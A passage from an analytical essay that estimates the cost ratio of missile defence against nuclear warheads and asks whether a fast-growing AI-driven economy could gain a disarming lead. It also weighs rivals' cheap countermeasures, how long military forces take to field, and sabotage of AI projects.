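(The full model also includes a land-based interceptor at $487 million apiece, and it saves shots by letting the defence see what it has hit before firing again. The close match is partly luck.)

The same calculation works as a general formula:

c = k × m × (price of an interceptor / price of a warhead with its share of the missile)

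Here k is the number of shots per object and m is the number of objects per warhead, including the warhead itself. If the rival put only one warhead on each missile, each warhead would cost five times as much to deliver and c would be a fifth as large.

Moric's missile price may also be too low. CBO (2025) projects that American nuclear forces will cost about $946 billion over ten years, including an allowance for overruns. That would buy about 22,500 missiles at $42 million each, far more than the United States has. Most of the money goes to other things, such as submarines, bombers and laboratories, and adding one missile to an existing force costs less than the average. But if a delivered warhead cost a rival three times Moric's figure, c would fall from 70 to 23.

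Interceptor prices vary at least as much. CBO's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* puts 40 more interceptors of the existing land-based type, with silos, at about $5 billion, or $125 million each. A new site with 20 of them would cost about $200 million per interceptor. The $487 million interceptor is the replacement model, and the United States plans to have only 64. Nobody has yet made long-range interceptors by the thousand, so today's prices are poor evidence of what they would cost if made in an automated factory.

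A more basic doubt is whether the interceptors work. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined American defences against intercontinental missiles. It concluded that within 15 years the existing land-based system could not be expected to cope reliably with more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*. If a defence can't distinguish warheads from decoys, and the rival can add decoys for almost nothing, c has no useful upper limit.

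### How many shots each warhead takes

Stopping 90% of an attack is far from enough to overcome deterrence. By Moric's count, at least 60 Chinese or 150 Russian warheads would still get through. A leading state that wants to attack without losing a city needs to expect fewer than one warhead to get through, which takes many more shots.

If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting and shots are independent, a warhead survives k shots with probability 0.5^k, so an average of N × 0.5^k out of N warheads get through. Against 600 warheads, nine shots at each let through an average of 1.2 and ten let through 0.6. To keep the average below one, the leader needs 10 shots per warhead, or 6,000 interceptors. Against 5,000 warheads, it needs 13 shots per warhead, or 65,000 interceptors.

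For comparison, the system that CBO estimates would cost $1.2 trillion includes 180 land-based interceptors and 192 of the type used on ships, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Back on CBO’s Trillion-Dollar Golden Dome Estimate*. If all 372 were in range, there would be enough to fire ten at each of 37 warheads.

An average of 0.6 warheads getting through still leaves a 44% chance that at least one of the 600 arrives. To bring that chance below 1%, the leader needs 16 shots per warhead, or 9,600 interceptors.

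The number of shots needed falls quickly as interceptors improve. The table gives c for an attack by 600 warheads, with expected arrivals held below one. "Equal prices" means an interceptor costs the same as a delivered warhead.

| Chance that an interceptor hits | Shots per warhead | c at equal prices | c at Moric's prices | c at Moric's prices, with nine decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
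| 50% | 10 | 10 | 71 | 714 |
| 90% | 3 | 3 | 21 | 214 |
| 99% | 2 | 2 | 14 | 143 |

The leader would also need fewer interceptors if it could check the result of its first shots before firing the rest. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, the leader could fire three at each warhead, then seven more at only the warheads that are left. The same small number would get through as if it had fired all ten at once, but the average number of shots per warhead would fall from 10 to 3.9, and c at Moric's prices from 71 to 28. A long-range missile coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves time for one or two such checks if the interceptors are in the right place.

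A plausible range for c is therefore about 10 to 100 if the attacker has no good decoys. It could fall to 2 or 3 if interceptors become both cheap and accurate, and good decoys could raise it into the hundreds.

### Decoys and shared failures

There is almost no air in space, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If the leader can't tell them apart, it has to shoot at everything. Nine decoys for each warhead would raise the number of interceptors needed from 6,000 to 60,000, or from 65,000 to 650,000. Decoys are probably the cheapest way for a rival to raise c. When they reach the atmosphere, drag slows them more than the warheads and exposes them. By then the leader has only a few minutes left, and its interceptors can defend only a small area.

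The calculation also depends on a weak assumption, that interceptors miss independently. Firing more of them helps if the misses have unrelated causes, but not if the radar is blind or the interceptors are all chasing the same convincing decoy. If there is a 1% chance that a shared failure like this disables the entire shield, an attack by 600 warheads has an expected six arrivals from that cause alone, and extra interceptors would not reduce that number. To keep it below one, the chance of such a failure must be less than 1 in 600.

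Aschenbrenner imagines thousands of interceptors for each missile that survives a first strike. A few dozen would be more than enough, even at 50% accuracy, if each shot hit or missed independently, but a shared flaw would make thousands fail together. Mass production solves the problem of numbers, leaving mostly the problems of sensing and unknown countermeasures.

The leader would also struggle to find out how reliable its shield was. To be 95% confident that the chance of a shared failure was below 1 in 600, it would need about 1,800 realistic tests in a row without one. According to Moric, America's land-based interceptors have hit their targets in 56% of tests, all scripted and run under controlled conditions. The targets did not try to evade interception, and none carried more than one warhead. A rival would keep its best countermeasures secret until it used them. Simulation by advanced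 AI might replace some of the tests, but only for countermeasures the leader had thought of.

### The lead that a given ratio requires

Once c is known, it is possible to work out how long a head start the leader needs. Suppose the leader spends a share sL of its output on the shield and the rival spends a share sF of its own on warheads. To offset every warhead that the rival adds, the leader must spend c times as much. Its output ratio R therefore has to satisfy

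R × sL / sF ≥ c

A head start of T gives a ratio of S × 2^(T/D), where D is the doubling time and S is the ratio of starting sizes. Putting this into the condition and solving for T gives the shortest lead that is enough:

T* = D × log₂(c × sF / (sL × S))

If c is 10, shares are equal, and the leader starts with half its rival's industry, T* is D × log₂(20), or 4.3 doublings. The starting ratio of 0.5 is close to the ratio of American to Chinese manufacturing value added. The table uses this ratio and equal shares throughout.

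| c | Doublings needed | Lead if D = 1 month | Lead if D = 3 months | Lead if D = 1 year | Lead if D = 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year | 2.6 years |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 months | 8 months | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.3 months | 13 months | 4.3 years | 11 years |
| 70 | 7.1 | 7 months | 21 months | 7 years | 19 years |
| 700 | 10.5 | 10 months | 31 months | 10 years | 27 years |

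Most measurements put the American lead in AI at four to eight months. Even if all of that lead carried over to industry, it would be long enough only if output doubled about every month, or every three months with c down to about 3. If output doubled yearly, which is close to Binder's estimate for a mature robot economy, a seven-month lead would be too short even at c = 1.

The lead required depends more on the doubling time than on c. A tenfold error in c changes it by 3.3 doublings, which is over three years if output doubles yearly but only about three months if it doubles monthly. Someone who expects monthly doubling can therefore accept nearly all of the critics' cost figures and still think a one-year lead would be enough.

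Spending shares can change the result as much as technology does. If the leader put 40% of its output into the shield, about the share the United States spent on the Second World War, and its rival put only 4% into warheads, the leader would need 3.3 fewer doublings. But a rival that believed its survival was at stake could mobilise too. The leader also has to pay for hunting submarines, stopping cruise missiles and everything else its military does, while the rival can concentrate on whichever weapon is hardest to stop. Spending on interceptors also leaves the leader less to reinvest in factories, so a very large sL would slow its growth.

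The result is very different for Russia, because the American economy is about 15 times as large. At c = 10 and equal shares, the United States would need no lead, and at c = 70 it would need 2.2 doublings. A high cost ratio therefore gives little protection to a country with a small economy. But the formula applies only to new warheads, so this doesn't mean that the United States could build such a shield now. It would first have to cover the thousands of warheads Russia bought in the past. The formula also assumes that the shield works.

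### Arsenals that stay fixed and arsenals that grow

If the rival's arsenal stays the same size, having enough time matters more to the leader than being ahead. In the most expensive case so far, the rival has 5,000 warheads with nine decoys each, and the 650,000 interceptors needed to stop them would cost $39 trillion at $60 million apiece. A leader that spent $1 trillion in the first year and kept spending the same share of an economy that doubled every year would have paid for them in a little over five years. At 3% growth, it would take 26 years. In either case, the spending would help only if the defence worked.

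A rival's arsenal might stay fixed because the rival is short of plutonium or uranium, observes an arms control treaty, or fails to notice the danger. It might also have too little time to build more warheads, if the leader's growth were fast enough.

As long as the rival keeps adding warheads, the leader must spend c times as much as the rival to offset them. Suppose c is 10, the leader has four times the rival's output, and both spend the same share of output on this competition. The leader can then offset only 40% of the new warheads. If the rival adds 1,000 in one year, 600 are not offset. Once both economies have doubled, the rival adds 2,000 a year and 1,200 are not offset. If both economies keep growing at the same rate, this leader becomes less safe every year even as it gets richer.

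The proponents' case is therefore much stronger against a rival that can't or won't expand its forces. Moric expects Russia and China to respond to Golden Dome by building more nuclear weapons, and CBO says they might do so to make sure they could still overwhelm it.

### When both sides scale up

So far, c has been a constant, but it could change when both sides build far more weapons than anyone has today. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. In their most detailed models, which cover ground invasions and the search for software flaws, more investment first helps the attacker and later the defender.

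For example, suppose a software system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender hasn't found and fixed.

- If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average.
- If each finds 50, it has 25.
- If each finds 90, it is back to 9, and if both find all 100 it has none.

The attacker benefits at first from gaps in the defender's coverage, but these gaps close later, when the defender covers nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the same would apply to a border, where an army large enough to hold every point would leave the invader no weak spot to concentrate its forces on.

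They doubt that missile defence works this way. For a ship under missile attack, they use the formula

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

A is the number of attacking missiles and D the number of defensive ones (not the doubling time). P is the chance that a defensive missile hits its target, and Q is the chance that an attacking missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. If 300 interceptors with a 50% chance of hitting face 100 missiles, and Q is 1, an average of 12.5 missiles get through. If 3,000 interceptors face 1,000 missiles, the ratio is the same but an average of 125 get through. The defence could avoid this increase only by filling the sky with so many interceptors that no missile had an open path, and Garfinkel and Dafoe think the interceptors would get in each other's way first.

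This supports the critics, because deterrence depends on the number of warheads that arrive, not the percentage. But the effect on cost is mild. To hold the number of arrivals steady, a leader whose interceptors each work half the time needs one more shot per warhead each time the rival's arsenal doubles. So 600 warheads take 10 shots each, 5,000 take 13, and a million would take 20. Even a build-up to a million only doubles c from its value at 600 warheads, which adds one doubling to the lead that the leader needs.

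Drones might be different because they can hover, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn, which might let a defender saturate the airspace around the site it is protecting. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms will eventually favour defence. If they do, this could hurt the leader, because its drones would be the attackers in Aschenbrenner's account. The rival would have to protect only its launchers, bases and command posts, and it might eventually have enough drones to do that.

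### How the ratio could fall

The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (1985) argued that the cost ratio was no longer a good reason to oppose SDI, because technology and costs change. Forty years later, published estimates of the ratio are still well above 1. That record is a reason to doubt optimism about any particular new weapon, but it comes from a period when interceptors were built slowly and in small numbers.

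Moric, a firm critic of Golden Dome, accepts that better technology and larger production runs could bring the price of an interceptor down to that of an attacking missile, which uses technology from the 1960s. He adds that the defence would still need a costly network of radars and satellites. Interceptors probably have more room to get cheaper than attacking missiles, since they are newer, more complicated and rarer.

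However, c depends on the price of interceptors relative to the price of the rival's missiles. Pimpale expects AI to make military equipment ten times cheaper. If that applied only to the leader, a $60 million interceptor would cost $6 million, and c at ten shots per warhead would fall from 71 to 7. If the rival's missiles also became ten times cheaper, c would stay at 71. A rival that automates a year or two after the leader would get most of the same savings by then, so a fall in c from cheaper manufacturing may be temporary.

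Sensors offer a larger gain. If AI and better instruments let the leader pick out the warhead from nine decoys, c would fall tenfold, and the rival would get no matching benefit from the same technology. The rival could respond by building better decoys or disguising its warheads as decoys. It could also avoid the shield. Moric points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia says it is developing to attack coastal cities, which no missile interceptor could stop.

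The greatest saving would come from destroying most of the arsenal before launch. If a first strike left the rival with 60 warheads out of 600, firing six interceptors at each would keep the expected number that get through below one. The leader would need 360 interceptors instead of 6,000, costing about $22 billion. Moric agrees that a shield may be efficient at "mopping-up" after such a strike, though he considers a successful first strike unlikely.

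In an arms race, a strike that reliably destroyed 90% of whatever the rival built would also make each surviving warhead ten times as expensive for the rival. But the rival would put its new warheads where they were hardest to find. Sam Winter-Levy said in an 80,000 Hours interview that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If one fully loaded submarine escaped, the leader would need eight shots at each warhead, or 1,600 interceptors, all within reach of wherever the submarine was.

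## How fast forces are built, and what a rival can do before the gap opens

Military forces take years to design, build and deploy, and a rival can use those years to respond. Calculating the lead that a shield requires from its cost leaves out this delay, because it assumes that output becomes a working weapon at once.

### Warheads and interceptors today

China has the world's fastest-growing nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon puts it in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and the low 600s through 2024, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates about 620 at the start of 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives about 600, with more in production.

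The growth of China's nuclear arsenal has slowed sharply. China added about 100 warheads a year between 2020 and 2024 on the Pentagon's figures, but only about 20 in 2025 on SIPRI's. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which would require adding roughly 75 to 95 a year. President Trump went further in November 2026, saying China would catch up with the United States within ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says China is building nuclear weapons ‘hot and heavy’*. The United States has about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile.

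American interceptor production is also due to grow. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin agreed with the Pentagon to raise yearly output of its Patriot interceptor from about 600 to 2,000 over seven years, and of its higher-reaching THAAD interceptor from 96 to 400. The table gives the doubling time for each change.

| Force | Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese warheads, 2020 to 2024 | About 200 to 600 | 2.5 years |
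| Chinese warheads, 2025 | 600 to 620 | 21 years |
| Chinese warheads, Pentagon projection for 2030 | 620 to 1,000 | 6 to 7 years |
| Chinese warheads, if they match today's American stockpile in ten years | 620 to 3,700 | 3.9 years |
| Patriot interceptors made each year | 600 to 2,000 | 4 years |
| THAAD interceptors made each year | 96 to 400 | 3.4 years |

All of these are much slower than the yearly doubling that Binder expects of a mature robot economy. At that rate, China's arsenal would pass 1,000 warheads in about eight months and reach 3,700 in a little over two and a half years.

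Patriot and THAAD defend against shorter-range missiles, so their production is only a guide to how fast interceptor factories expand. The ship-based interceptor that might stop an intercontinental missile is much rarer, and the Pentagon requested only 12 in its 2025 budget. If production started at 12 a year and doubled yearly, the United States would need about nine years to make the 6,000 interceptors needed against 600 warheads, assuming each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. A government in a hurry would convert other factories first, as the United States did in the Second World War.

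Today's rates are also poor evidence of how fast either country could build if it felt threatened. The early American stockpile doubled every eight months. According to the Federation of American Scientists, China's pace depends on how quickly it fills its new silos and produces plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Both are partly matters of choice. No treaty now caps the American, Russian or Chinese arsenal. New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

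Russia already has about 4,400 warheads in its stockpile and has focused on new ways to deliver them. President Putin unveiled the Poseidon underwater drone and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, in March 2018, and announced tests of both in October 2025. Doubling time matters little for weapons like these, which are meant to go around a shield rather than outnumber its interceptors, but their slow development is relevant. More than seven years passed between the unveiling and those tests, and development had begun earlier.

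### From factory output to a fielded force

Before a new weapon can be used, engineers have to design and test it, factories have to make it in quantity, and the military has to put it in place, train crews and write plans for using it. AI could shorten design a great deal. Tests, rocket launches and exercises are physical and take time, although a country with more factories can run more of them at once. Pimpale notes that the United States is already pursuing the radar satellites he thinks could find submarines, and that the first will launch in 2028.

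Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that militaries generally adopt a technology much more slowly than engineers invent it. He expects the delay to be especially long for an attack on a nuclear arsenal, in which thousands of steps must work without error.

Let L be the delay between producing a weapon and having it ready for use. The forces in the field then reflect what the country produced L years ago. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year delay means that new weapons are arriving at a quarter of the rate at which factories are making them. As with delays in building factories, only the difference between the two countries changes the lead:

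effective lead = T − (L for the leader − L for the follower)

where T is the leader's head start in industry. The follower's delay may well be shorter, because it can go on making missiles it already knows how to make, while the leader needs new systems to stop them. Suppose the leader is 18 months ahead but takes three years to field a new shield, and the follower can field more of its existing missiles in one. The effective lead is minus six months, so the follower's missiles are ready first.

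China could also respond without making new warheads, by deploying those it keeps in storage. SIPRI estimates that only about 34 of its warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, compared with roughly 1,800 each for the United States and Russia. According to Yeni Şafak's *Asian nuclear powers expand arsenals as China adds warheads* (2026), China has been loading hundreds of missiles into silos in the north and working on 30 more launch sites in the east.

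### A three-year response

Suppose two countries start out equal. The leader's industry begins to double every year, and its rival becomes alarmed after six months and then needs three years to respond. The leader spends a constant share of its output on weapons and fields them two years after making them. The last column shows the total weapons the leader has both made since growth began and fielded, measured in years of its original arms production.

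| Year | Event | Leader's output | New weapons in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rapid growth begins | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | The rival becomes alarmed | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | The first new weapons are ready | 4 | 0 |
| 3.5 | The rival completes its response | 11 | 2.6 |
| 5 | | 32 | 10 |
| 7 | | 128 | 45 |

By the time the rival has responded, the leader's factories are producing 11 times as much as at the start. But the new weapons it has fielded amount to only 2.6 years of its original production, so a rival that started with the same production could match them in 2.6 years without automating anything. If the rival took 18 months to become alarmed instead of six, the leader's new weapons would amount to 6.7 years of its original production.

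The leader's forces then grow quickly, so a single round of rearmament would not protect the rival for long. A response that makes the leader's task m times as large delays the leader by D × log₂(m), where D is the doubling time. If China's arsenal grew for three years at its 2020–2024 pace, it would reach about 1,400 warheads. The leader would then need about 15,400 interceptors instead of 6,200, or 2.5 times as many. That would delay the leader by 1.3 years if output doubled yearly. Nine good decoys for each warhead would add another 3.3 years.

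The rival might instead spend the three years automating its own industry. The output ratio would then stop rising at 11, which is enough for a shield that costs 10 times as much as the warheads it intercepts, but far too little for one that costs 70 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. By the time the rival finished responding, the leader's output would have grown only 1.8-fold on Binder's schedule for the early years. If output doubled every three months from the start, the leader would by then have fielded 23 years' worth of its original arms production, or almost 370 years' worth if it could cut its own delay to one year. A three-year response is therefore fast enough for the slow start that Binder describes, but much too slow for the growth that Shulman describes.

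### Why a nuclear force is hard to disarm

Some of the rival's best responses take far less than three years. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who worked on technology competition with China, see this as one reason AI is unlikely to undo deterrence soon. They think AI would help an attacker find the rival's nuclear weapons, disable the networks that carry launch orders, and intercept missiles, but that each task would remain very difficult.

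Finding submarines means searching tens of millions of square miles of noisy water for vessels so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors and ships protect them.

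Pimpale is more optimistic about finding submarines. He writes that satellite radar can detect a submarine's wake in some conditions, and that lasers could find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. He accepts that satellites would reveal positions only temporarily, so the attacker would need underwater drones to follow each submarine. A production lead could help most here, since automated factories could make millions of drones. Winter-Levy replies that today's drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without being noticed. Factories alone would not solve the communication problem.

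Mobile launchers look more exposed. Winter-Levy calls finding them a proven use of AI, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine and because narrowing down a launcher's location leaves the attacker less area to bomb.

Nuclear command networks may be vulnerable to hacking, but the American one has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Destroying the leadership might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may order their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

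The attacker also can't rehearse against real submarines or a real command network, because a trial run might look like the start of the war. Lalwani asks whether a president would act if an AI system claimed to know with complete certainty where all of China's weapons were. Even if the claim were correct, it might not persuade the president.

Specialists and policymakers disagree about how successful an attack on a nuclear arsenal must be. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little because the rest would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long given more weight to limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who took the second view might threaten war with a much less effective force, and so would need a shorter lead.

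### Cheap responses and their dangers

Raising the share of warheads that survive a first strike from 10% to 20% leaves a rival with as many surviving warheads as doubling its arsenal would, and it may require only trucks, tunnels and netting. The table lists responses that Lalwani, Winter-Levy, Pimpale, and Goldstein and Salib discuss, none of which requires the rival to match the leader's growth.

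| Response | How it helps the rival | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nets over roads, dummy launchers, faster driving | The attacker must search and bomb a larger area | Accidents with armed missiles on the move |
| Launching on warning | Missiles leave before they can be destroyed | A false alarm could start a war |
| Fewer radio messages to the forces | Less for the attacker to intercept | Commanders may miss an order to stand down |
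| Launch authority for junior officers, or automatic launch | Killing the leaders doesn't prevent retaliation | An unauthorised or accidental launch |
| Underwater drones, or bombs smuggled in beforehand | Warheads avoid the missile shield | Discovery could provoke the attack that the rival fears |
| Attacks on satellites | Launchers can move unseen | The leader may take it as the start of a war |

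The leader can make some of these responses even more dangerous. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, while a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A government that relied on launching first would have only a few minutes to decide whether a warning was real. Goldstein and Salib mention a dead-hand system that would launch unless someone sent it a coded message at regular intervals. Such a system could still work after all of a country's leaders had died, but a broken transmitter might set it off.

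These risks fall on both countries. If such measures raised the chance of accidental nuclear war to an illustrative 1% a year, the chance over ten years would be almost 10%, so both countries could be in danger even if deterrence held. The rival would have a reason to adopt these measures as soon as it began to doubt its deterrent, long before the leader had a working shield.

### When a window could open

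Lalwani and Winter-Levy's confidence depends on the rival having time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast threatened countries adapt. If the advantage arrives first, those countries are vulnerable until they adapt. They say that a jump from human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months could change their conclusion, although the attacker would still be limited by physics and its own institutions.

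A rival that responds slowly can give the other side a temporary advantage even when technology advances gradually. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was much better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

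Winter-Levy thinks the most dangerous advance would be one that rivals can't see. For example, the United States could use better AI to analyse intelligence it already collects, and outsiders might not know. An industrial build-up is much easier to notice, because it fills the ocean with sensors and the land with factories and interceptor sites. This counts against the version of the claim that relies on production, because factories could supply the enormous numbers of weapons that proponents describe but would also give the rival more warning than a software breakthrough would.

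AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could improve military deception so much that it acts as a "fog of war machine" and keeps deterrence intact. It is uncertain how well this would work for a follower with weaker AI, since the leader could use better AI to see through the deception.

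### Sabotage before the lead grows

A rival that doubts it can protect its arsenal might try to stop the leader's AI project instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect this to be the normal state of affairs between great powers. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction". No state would accept a rival's sole control of superintelligence, they argue, so any bid for it would provoke sabotage. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

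1. Spying on the project's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

They think the leader could not easily protect itself. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The leader could also lose its lead during the extra years.

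Sabotage would be most effective early, because the largest data centres are few and easy to find, whereas an automated economy would have factories all over the country. Pimpale also lists sabotage among the follower's options, but warns that it would come too late once the leader had trained sufficiently capable AI.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a small lead in AI could grow until China felt it had to act. An intelligence explosion could make the lead large, and the leader could then interfere with its rival's AI and build an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. In this account, the industrial advantage comes after the rival has had a chance to notice the gap in AI.

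Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely, and doubts that American companies could keep Chinese spies out. China might still misjudge what it saw, because many influential people there are sceptical that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and because predicting a new technology's effects is harder than observing its progress. If AI improved too fast, it could take China by surprise, but if it improved too slowly, the United States might never get far enough ahead to threaten China. Delaney thinks a process lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond.

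He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Most measurements put the American lead at four to eight months, so a six-month delay could remove most or all of it.

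The 25% estimate is one researcher's judgement. It would fall to 15% if each of his three probabilities were ten percentage points lower, and rise to 39% if each were ten points higher. Strategic analysis of this kind can identify moves that a growth model leaves out, and what each government would have to believe before making them. Because no government has faced this situation, the analysis can't measure how often they would act.

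The historical cases that Hendrycks and colleagues cite are mixed. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iran's uranium enrichment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Neither case shows what a country would do to a rival that could destroy its cities.

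The usual reason given for racing to superintelligence is that whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that if rivals believe this too, they have a strong motive to attack before the project is finished. The leader could avoid that risk only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, couldn't see its progress, or thought they might win the race themselves. Secrecy may not help, because a rival that can spy might steal the results and keep pace, and one that can't might resort to force. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

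They model the choice as a "trust dilemma". Each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it doesn't. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is the better choice when

10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

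The result depends heavily on the 2 points assigned to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a country would need to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, a country would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do. Someone who believes that a production lead would bring safe and complete dominance might well score it that high. Katzke and Futerman think the score should be low, because a country that raced alone might be attacked before it finished, lose control of its AI, or see a small group use the AI to seize power at home.
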